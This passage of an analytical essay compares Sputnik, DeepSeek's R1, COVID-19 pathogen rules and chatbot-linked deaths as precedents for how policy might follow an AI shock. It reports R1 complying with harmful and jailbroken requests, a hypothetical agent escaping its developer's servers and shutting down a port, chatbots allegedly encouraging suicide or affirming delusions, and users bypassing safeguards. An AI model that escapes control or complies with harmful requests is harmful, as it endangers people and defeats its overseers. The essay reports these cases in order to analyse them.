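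Three further events kept the alarm going. In November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* reports that the outcry in the American press had helped persuade them to launch it, so the reaction to the first shock contributed to the second. On 6 December Vanguard exploded on its launch pad in front of television cameras. The same month, newspapers published the findings of the Gaither Committee, a panel that Eisenhower had asked to study fallout shelters. The panel, most of whose members did not know what the U-2 had photographed, went well beyond its brief and warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground by 1959.

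### How frightened was the public?

Historians disagree about whether the launch of Sputnik caused widespread panic. The usual account, found in Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge*, is that it did and that Eisenhower failed to calm it. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis.

Many polls support Mieczkowski. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records a discussion of these polls a year after the launch. In one poll, 46% of Americans thought their country was at least level with the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and only 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind. The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79%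 to 57% during 1957, but Robinson concluded that the decline had come in the summer, before the launch.

American Heritage (1997) cites more worrying results. Gallup found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviets could wipe out most American cities within hours.

These polls conflict less than they seem to. In the first, 49% thought the United States was behind in some way, close to the half that Gallup found. Many people evidently believed the Soviets were ahead but expected the United States to overtake them. The fear about cities came after the second satellite, the Gaither leak and the Vanguard explosion, so it wasn't a response to Sputnik alone.

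The social psychologist Donald Michael told the 1958 seminar that if there had been any trauma, it was in Washington, where officials had judged public feeling by the volume of news coverage. In a scenario, a few hundred politicians, officials and editors who believe the public is terrified may therefore be enough to explain a burst of spending, even if it isn't.

### What the alarm paid for

Eisenhower gave way on several points but agreed to less spending than others wanted. The Gaither Committee had asked for another $3–5 billion a year for defence, and he agreed to about $2 billion. DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* dates the agency's creation, under the name ARPA, to 7 February 1958. The agency took charge of military space projects at first and later funded the research that led to the internet.

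On 29 July, Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, after both chambers of Congress passed it unanimously. The new agency was largely a reorganization, and according to *Birth of NASA*, it absorbed more than 8,000 employees from an existing aeronautics agency, along with Vanguard and other military projects. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* puts its budget at $331 million in 1959, $964 million in 1961 and $5.25 billion in 1965. Most of that growth followed President Kennedy's decision to send people to the Moon, which he announced in May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviets put the first person into space.

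The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, received $49.5 million in the 1958 financial year and $132.9 million in 1959, according to NSF figures. By 1968 it received $500.3 million. Sputnik explains much of the jump in 1959, but the budget was already growing before the launch. It rose from $16.0 million to $38.6 million in the financial year that ended three months earlier.

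The education law is the clearest example of how people used the shock. For years the Senate had passed bills to give federal money to schools, and they had failed in the House. Southern members feared that the money would bring desegregation, business groups opposed federal control, and others argued over Catholic schools. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, recalls writing to Senator Lister Hill after the launch that this was the chance they had been waiting for. He says Hill's staff had a bill by January. McClure also came up with what he called its "God-awful title", because a bill for defence would be hard to attack.

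Eisenhower's administration had begun its own plan to improve science teaching before Sputnik. The House concentrated on denouncing the scholarships in the bill, replaced them with loans, and passed nearly everything else. Eisenhower signed the law on 2 September 1958. In its first year it provided $30.5 million in student loan funds to 1,201 colleges and universities, along with money for graduate fellowships and language teaching.

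As with the drug laws, the shock of Sputnik led to the adoption of proposals that already existed, in this case for more rockets, laboratories and science teachers. NASA and ARPA still exist, so they easily pass the five-year test of durability. But much of the spending was based on the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than America. By the summer of 1961 American satellite photographs had confirmed that America had more, but Kennedy had already campaigned on closing the supposed gap and won.

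### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1. That figure left out earlier research and the cost of the chips, but it was still far less than most people had expected.

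Specialists had already noticed V3, which had been public since December. The wider shock came a week after R1's release, when DeepSeek's app was the most popular free download in Apple's American store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its market value. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* puts the loss at $593 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday.

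Investors' main fear was that cheaper methods would leave AI companies needing fewer of Nvidia's chips, rather than a threat to national security. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, thought this fear might be exaggerated. Andreessen, the investor who had campaigned to free Sydney, had already given R1 a political interpretation by calling it "AI's Sputnik moment", as Fortune (2025) reported. President Trump told Americans that evening that the release should be a wake-up call and that their industries had to be "laser-focused on competing", as quoted in California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, reports that Trump also welcomed faster and cheaper methods.

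Much of what people later described as America's answer to DeepSeek had begun before the market fell.

| American decision | Date in 2025 | Was it a response to DeepSeek? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres | 21 January | No; construction at the first site had begun in 2024 |
| Trump orders officials to remove barriers to AI and write an action plan | 23 January | No; it carried out a campaign promise |
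| Texas and other states ban DeepSeek from government devices | From 31 January | Yes |
| The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April | Partly; officials had discussed limits under President Biden |
| The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" | July | Mostly no; the January order had required it |

The decisions most clearly connected with DeepSeek therefore aimed to keep a rival's product out or slow the rival down. Even the chip restriction was short-lived, since the government agreed to let H20 sales resume that summer. Congress created no new agency and passed nothing like the 1958 education law.

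One reason is that the American government was already trying to speed AI up. Eisenhower resisted a race and his critics used Sputnik to push him into one, whereas Trump had ordered faster development four days before Nvidia's shares fell. DeepSeek is weak evidence that a shock causes acceleration, but better evidence that it gives people who already want acceleration a stronger argument. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing, and asked for protection from state AI laws. The House voted in May to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

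### One event, two readings

R1 could also have frightened people because its makers did not control it. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on it shortly after its release, and it refused none of them. DeepSeek could not recall the copies that people had downloaded. In September 2025 a US government testing centre found that, with a common jailbreak, a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Commerce Secretary used the results to argue for American AI companies and against relying on foreign AI.

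A branch point can use the same ambiguity. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes from its developer's servers and shuts down the port of Singapore for two days. One American senator could accurately say that China now has a cyberweapon, and argue that the United States needs a better one. Another could say, just as accurately, that the company couldn't stop its own agent and that American companies might not be able to stop theirs.

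Speaking first helps, but it wasn't enough after Sputnik. Eisenhower's press secretary was answering questions on the night of the launch. Symington's account still prevailed because he named a culprit and a remedy, while the White House said that nothing was wrong and kept its best evidence secret. An AI company that knows its rival is behind but keeps the evidence private could be in the same position. The first speaker is more likely to prevail if outsiders can check its explanation.

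The reaction also depends on whose system it is. A foreign model is easily seen as a sign of a race between countries, while a domestic one draws attention to the company that built it. However, the argument about China came up again in the American debate after July 2026, even though the models involved were OpenAI's.

The readiness of institutions probably matters most. In 1957 von Braun promised a satellite within sixty days if the government let him try. Scientists had lists of research to fund, and McClure's committee had years of failed education bills. Almost everyone who helped define the crisis could expect a share of the money. Restraint offers fewer such rewards, and much of it is useless unless the rival also agrees. A scenario in which the control reading wins should therefore include inspectors who can start work within weeks, a bill that gives them authority, and a channel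 to the rival government.

Eisenhower also tried restraint. In January 1958 he proposed to the Soviet premier that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes, but the Soviets tied the idea to the removal of American bases abroad. The two countries agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. By then the United States had more than a thousand long-range missiles on the ground, which the treaty didn't affect.

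## COVID-19 and the rules on dangerous pathogen research

Within a year of Sputnik, which killed nobody, the United States had a new space agency and a new education law. COVID-19 killed millions, yet it is the usual example of a wasted warning. The complaint is about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect a new species. They do this to predict how diseases might evolve and to design vaccines, but critics fear that an altered microbe could escape and start a pandemic.

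The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It argues that COVID-19 should have led to a ban on the riskiest pathogen experiments. Dangerous germs had escaped from laboratories fairly regularly before 2020, and some biosecurity experts had warned that one might start a pandemic. COVID-19 then drew the world's attention to pandemics, and nobody could rule out a laboratory accident as the cause. A ban would have sacrificed little, because few scientists do these experiments and the benefits so far have been negligible. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and the issue had become so political that a ban might be harder to get than before the pandemic.

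The argument doesn't depend on a laboratory origin being likely. Estimates of the pandemic's excess deaths commonly range from 15 to 35 million, so a 10% chance that research caused it gives an expected toll of 1.5 to 3.5 million deaths.

The evidence supports the premise about the origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. That June an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) thought most of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but it ruled nothing out because China had not provided the data needed to exclude a laboratory accident. The premises that a ban would be cheap and that nobody imposed one are weaker.

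### American rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The first big change to American rules came in May 2024, just over four years after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the pandemic and American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan prompted it. The new policy combined the rules for research that could help somebody make a weapon with those for research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It required special review of more experiments, but was narrower than a proposal from the year before. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government as too lax, gave it an A minus.

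Universities had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials took more than 14 months to do so.

In the meantime, the order suspended federal funding for anything that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. By July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, had suspended more than 40 awards and flagged another 172. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards. Many were meant to identify the genes that let the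 bacterium survive antibiotics. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually curable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH reviewers had considered nearly a dozen of these studies safe, but a deputy director overruled them.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally came in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. The experiment must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously damaging society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. If a project might meet both conditions, a new independent board reviews it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who find that their work meets both must stop at once and report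 it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The United States banned the riskiest research, at least when it is publicly funded, a little over six years after the pandemic began. The supplement's claim was still mostly right when it appeared, and its notes acknowledged that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding such work. The claim remains largely right about the rest of the world, because the American policy encourages other countries to stop but can't force them to.

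The ban has large gaps even within the United States. Stopping all such research would take a new law, according to a footnote in the policy. An institution that receives no federal money can continue the research, though doing so may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The policy also permits most purely computational work, including the design of new microbes. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will monitor how biologists use AI but won't prohibit funding for it.

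How much harm the ban does depends on how officials apply the definition. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) expects the ban to make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its members have an interest in keeping their grants, but the tuberculosis suspensions show that the worry is reasonable. Banning a dozen notorious experiments would do very little harm, but the 2025 suspensions covered much more than that, and the projects were still on hold when NIH announced the new policy.

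### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO calls it legally binding, but countries can't sign it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, a country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return countries would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

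The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans, one from African governments and one from the EU. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who holds the samples and data and on when a company would start to owe something in return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September talks as calm but inconclusive. In November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

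Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but those treaties required little of them. The annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement is harder to agree on because it covers who gets vaccines first in an emergency, and companies and rich countries have a lot to lose. Governments found it easier to revise the existing International Health Regulations. They adopted the changes in 2024, and since September 2025 WHO has been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert.

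Even a completed Pandemic Agreement would do little about the main concern raised in the supplement. The agreement mostly covers detecting outbreaks and sharing the means to fight them, and it doesn't ban any type of research.

### What went backwards

American states reacted to the pandemic faster than the federal government did, but many of them restricted health officials rather than laboratories. By September 2021 at least 26 states had passed laws limiting what officials could do in an emergency, such as an Ohio law that lets legislators cancel a health order. In June 2026 the Ohio law reached five years, the threshold for durable policy change. None of the new American rules on pathogen research can reach it before 2029. In many states, the pandemic's longest-lasting legal effect may therefore be to leave them less protected against the next one.

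Trust in vaccines also fell, mainly among Republicans. In Pew surveys, the share of Republicans who thought schools should require healthy children to be vaccinated against measles dropped from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Before the pandemic, about 95% of American children starting school were vaccinated against measles, which is the level usually needed to prevent outbreaks. By the 2024–25 school year, the rate had fallen to 92.5%.

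Spending on preparedness had risen after an earlier crisis and then declined. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year to prepare for emergencies. By 2023 the same programme received about $735 million, and inflation had reduced its value much further. During COVID-19 Congress approved roughly $4.6 trillion in relief. President Biden's 2021 plan to prepare for future pandemics would have cost about $65 billion over seven to ten years, or 1.4% of the relief total, and Congress funded very little of it.

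Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed. In 2025 the administration also cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the first type to be ready against COVID-19. In four months, NIH ended more than 2,500 research grants of all kinds, worth at least $3.2 billion. Judges ordered some of these cuts reversed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

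By August 2026 the Trump administration was reviving some of its biosecurity work, which the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* attributes to growing fear of biological attacks that use AI. If so, officials were more willing to pay for protection against a possible future attack than against a repeat of COVID-19. The revival was incomplete, and a month later the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging Trump to restore the White House's biosecurity capacity.

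### Why prevention lagged

A much smaller scare in 2014 shows how much a clear cause helps in getting research restricted. That June, a government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax. Weeks later, forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom near Washington. Nobody died, but neither incident could be blamed on nature or a foreign government. In October the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and the pause lasted until December 2017. These restrictions came about four months after the anthrax incident, whereas restrictions after COVID-19, whose origin is uncertain, took years.

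Doubt about the cause of COVID-19 weakened the case for action and also made it harder to know which action to take, because the two explanations call for different remedies. If the virus came from animals, scientists should look for similar viruses in the wild before they reach people, but if it came from a laboratory, collecting and studying wild viruses is part of the danger. NIH had to choose when it revived its network for studying emerging diseases in October 2026. It banned the network from searching for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider contrary to the programme's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The simple expected-value argument does not account for the possibility that a precaution against one cause can leave people more exposed to the other.

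Uncertainty among experts is only part of the explanation. In a 2023 poll by YouGov for the *Economist*, about two-thirds of Americans thought that the virus had probably or definitely come from a Chinese laboratory. The attribution was therefore strong by the test used for candidate AI events, which depends on what the public believes. But people directed much of their anger at China and American officials, rather than at a type of experiment that most had never heard of. On 29 July 2026, the day after NIH announced the new ban, a Republican-led Senate committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who was the government's leading infectious-disease expert during the pandemic. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reports that he declined to answer dozens of questions.

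**Partisan division** had a more complicated effect than the supplement suggests. Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), opens by blaming the Biden administration for lax oversight. Critics' responses were also partisan, and Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* treated the order as an extension of the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. Yet both administrations tightened the rules, and *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, placed the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition". Politicization probably helped to produce the ban, since the laboratory theory was popular with the party that won the 2024 election. It also made the rules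 less stable. Trump set aside Biden's policy before universities had started to follow it, and the next president could set aside Trump's.

People were also tired of the subject, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. In September 2026 an architect of the Pandemic Agreement warned that delay could put the process at risk (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

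Governments put most of their COVID-19 money and effort into the immediate emergency. A government that neglected hospitals or unemployed workers in 2020 would have faced protests within weeks. There was no such pressure to improve laboratory rules, which might prevent a pandemic only many years later.

The emergency response did have one major success, the rapid development of a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized a vaccine that December. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps, was about four years. As with the drug laws, the preparation came first, because researchers had spent years on mRNA and on the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. Governments did act on the warning, and their response saved millions of lives, but it was a defence against the disease and did not address dangerous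 pathogen research.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The cause of a pandemic is unusually hard to establish, so COVID-19 is a poor guide to how people would react to a disaster that AI had plainly caused, such as a break-in recorded in the developer's own logs. It is more relevant to events in which AI's role would be disputed, including a pandemic that somebody started with AI's help. For such events, scenario writers can expect years of argument about the cause, with each side proposing different remedies.

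The delay is the most worrying part of the comparison. The first major American rule came just over four years after the start of the pandemic, and the ban came after more than six. In *AI 2027*, humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control comes two months after the leak.

Defining dangerous AI research could also cause problems like the tuberculosis suspensions. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to learn how to detect deception. A hastily written ban on building deceptive AI might stop this research without covering a company that had accidentally trained its model to deceive.

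AI would be harder to restrain than pathogen research for two reasons. First, hardly anyone makes money from gain-of-function research, so its defenders are mostly scientists, whereas AI companies have investors, customers and lobbyists. Second, the American government could restrict much of the pathogen research by withholding funding, but most frontier AI is privately funded. A president who wanted a similar ban on AI would need, from the start, the kind of law that the 2026 policy still lacks.

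## Deaths linked to chatbots, the lawsuits and the new laws

When a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family can often read what the chatbot wrote. Since 2024, these chat logs have led to lawsuits, state laws and changes to the chatbots, often within months. Nearly all of these responses concern children, suicide or violence.

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology. She claimed the app was dangerously defective and the company had been negligent.

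In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Tech Justice Law, which represents families in these cases, stresses that Google and the founders had to remain defendants. The ruling meant only that the claims could succeed if the facts were as the plaintiff described them. No jury heard the evidence, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement set no precedent.

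Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company. They claim that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death. It said in November 2025 that Adam had thought about suicide for years and had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

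The Raine case has moved slowly since then. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a judge coordinated it with 11 other cases against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until another judge could take over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases described in the original request involve deaths, and only two of the five people who died were minors. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court did not approve the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side until August 2026, a year after the Raines sued. More suits followed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, as Tech Justice Law (2026) announced.

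### Tumbler Ridge and other killings

Later suits concern people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate and hers both sued OpenAI. One suit claims ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause that suit while the state cases continued. He reasoned that OpenAI might have known about different risks to users and to other people, according to Daily Journal. In Florida, a woman claims ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

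The largest group of lawsuits follows a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. In 2025 OpenAI's safety system had flagged her conversations about gun violence, and the company had banned her account that June without telling the police, but she opened another one. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the first account thought she was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says that its review found no credible and imminent planning.

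In September, 30 students and school staff joined seven families who were already suing OpenAI in a California federal court over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blaming OpenAI for the new suits because it left mediation. The province sued on 21 September. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that there were 41 suits by November and that OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all.

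The judge has not ruled on that request, but on 3 December she ordered OpenAI to make most of the shooter's conversations public on 8 December. She withheld the parts about making weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI had earlier refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company also fought a separate order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

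This dispute suggests that chatbot harms can be hard to attribute. Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations on his phone, but the families in Tumbler Ridge needed a court to make the company release the shooter's. A lawsuit can therefore help show what part a chatbot played long before the case is decided.

### Product, speech and cause

American law is stricter with makers of products than with providers of services. If a badly designed toaster catches fire, its maker may have to pay damages even if the company took reasonable care. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. Chatbot companies reply that they provide a service, or that any harm came from ideas, which courts seldom treat as products. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom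 guide was not liable to readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants.

Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in it. This distinction will be harder to apply to the coordinated ChatGPT cases, where the plaintiffs say one defect is the model's tendency to agree with its users. That tendency looks like design because a company can produce it through training, but users encounter it only in the text the model writes.

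Chatbot companies also argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what their models write. In a motion quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to failed suits over music, films and video games. Conway answered that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law takes this to mean that the output isn't protected, because no human intended it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* says more cautiously that she declined to decide, which fits her words better.

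OpenAI made a similar argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases in November 2026. Even if a court accepts the argument, it might not give complete protection. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text and telephone, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction.

**Causation** may be the hardest part to prove. A plaintiff has to show that the death wouldn't have happened without the company's conduct, and that the company could have foreseen such a result. Courts have often treated a suicide or another person's crime as breaking the connection between the company's conduct and the death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is 1.2 million people a week, and some of them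 would die whatever the chatbot wrote, which makes causation even harder to prove. Records of what a person read can't establish what that person would have done otherwise.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI caused the deaths by not warning the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. Officers would have had about eight months to act on the call. But they had already visited the home over mental health concerns, so a court can't assume that another warning would have been enough.

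People normally have no legal duty to warn others about a stranger. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If Stacey wins, companies could have an incentive to review fewer dangerous conversations, because what they learn from a review might make them liable. A law that required the reviews would remove this incentive.

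### California's law and those that followed

State legislators acted before any court had decided these questions. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it. The legislature passed it about two weeks after the Raines sued, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. The law has been in effect since January 2026.

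Companies must now tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They need a published procedure for keeping their chatbots from encouraging suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater.

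Legislators removed some stricter measures from SB 243 before passing it, including outside audits and limits on rewards that keep people coming back. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He thought that bill might effectively ban minors from using any companion chatbots.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar suicide-prevention procedure and regular reminders for users of all ages. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026. The California bill, like the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, was already under discussion when a new shock arrived. But legislators had written it within a few months of Garcia's suit, so a narrow bill evidently doesn't need years of preparation.

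**State attorneys general** have used older consumer-protection laws. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and then, in June 2026, brought what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first state-led suit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main claim is that OpenAI promised safety, especially to parents, while its products did harm. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

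AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December 2026 to ask for five safeguards. Chatbots would refuse to help people modify guns illegally or buy them without background checks. If a user who mentions guns also seems violent or suicidal, the chatbot would enter a crisis mode that the user couldn't escape by calling the conversation role play. People would review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and companies would publish and audit their gun-safety policies. The letters are only requests, but the prosecutors who signed them can bring criminal cases.

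### What the companies changed

Companies have moved faster than the courts.

| Change | Date | What had happened shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI announces more protection for minors and a pop-up that refers users to a suicide helpline | October 2024 | Garcia sued the same week |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls | 29 September 2025 | The Raines sued five weeks earlier, and Adam's father testified in the Senate on 16 September |
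| Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced 29 October 2025, complete by 25 November | Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October; two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors on 28 October |
| OpenAI changes its rules for referring users to the police | February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting took place about two weeks earlier |

The timing suggests that a lawsuit or a hearing affects when a company acts, though it doesn't prove that the pressure caused each change, since the companies may already have been working on some of them. OpenAI told Canadian politicians that under the new rules in the last change, it would have referred the shooter's banned account to the police. But the prosecutors complain that OpenAI still has no mandatory policy of reporting users who plan to hurt others.

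Courts can act quickly when a plaintiff asks them to prevent a specific harm. In April 2026 a woman asked for an order to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI suspended his account the day before she sued. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

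### Could narrow laws lead to broader ones?

Chatbot deaths have got further than most candidate events along the six links from event to lasting policy. People noticed them, blamed AI and demanded restraint, and several states passed binding laws. Those laws can't meet the five-year test of durability before October 2029, counting from Garcia's suit. Their larger weakness is scope, because a company could fully comply with SB 243 while training a model that its own staff couldn't control.

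Lawsuits have a similar limit, because they mostly make companies pay after somebody has been hurt. That threat can make a company more careful about harms it could afford to compensate, but it gives the company much less reason to guard against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over or leave nobody to sue.

One objection is that narrow laws are a first step. Legislators learn how AI works, prosecutors build expertise, and a court that requires careful testing to protect teenagers might later require it for other reasons. The October suits give this some support. Besides harm to children, the attorneys general raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the July 2026 incident. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. An official who sued mainly over chatbots and children could therefore ask a court to examine something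 much closer to the dangers in AI scenarios. However, the complaints include agents only because of a different incident, and no court has accepted the claims yet.

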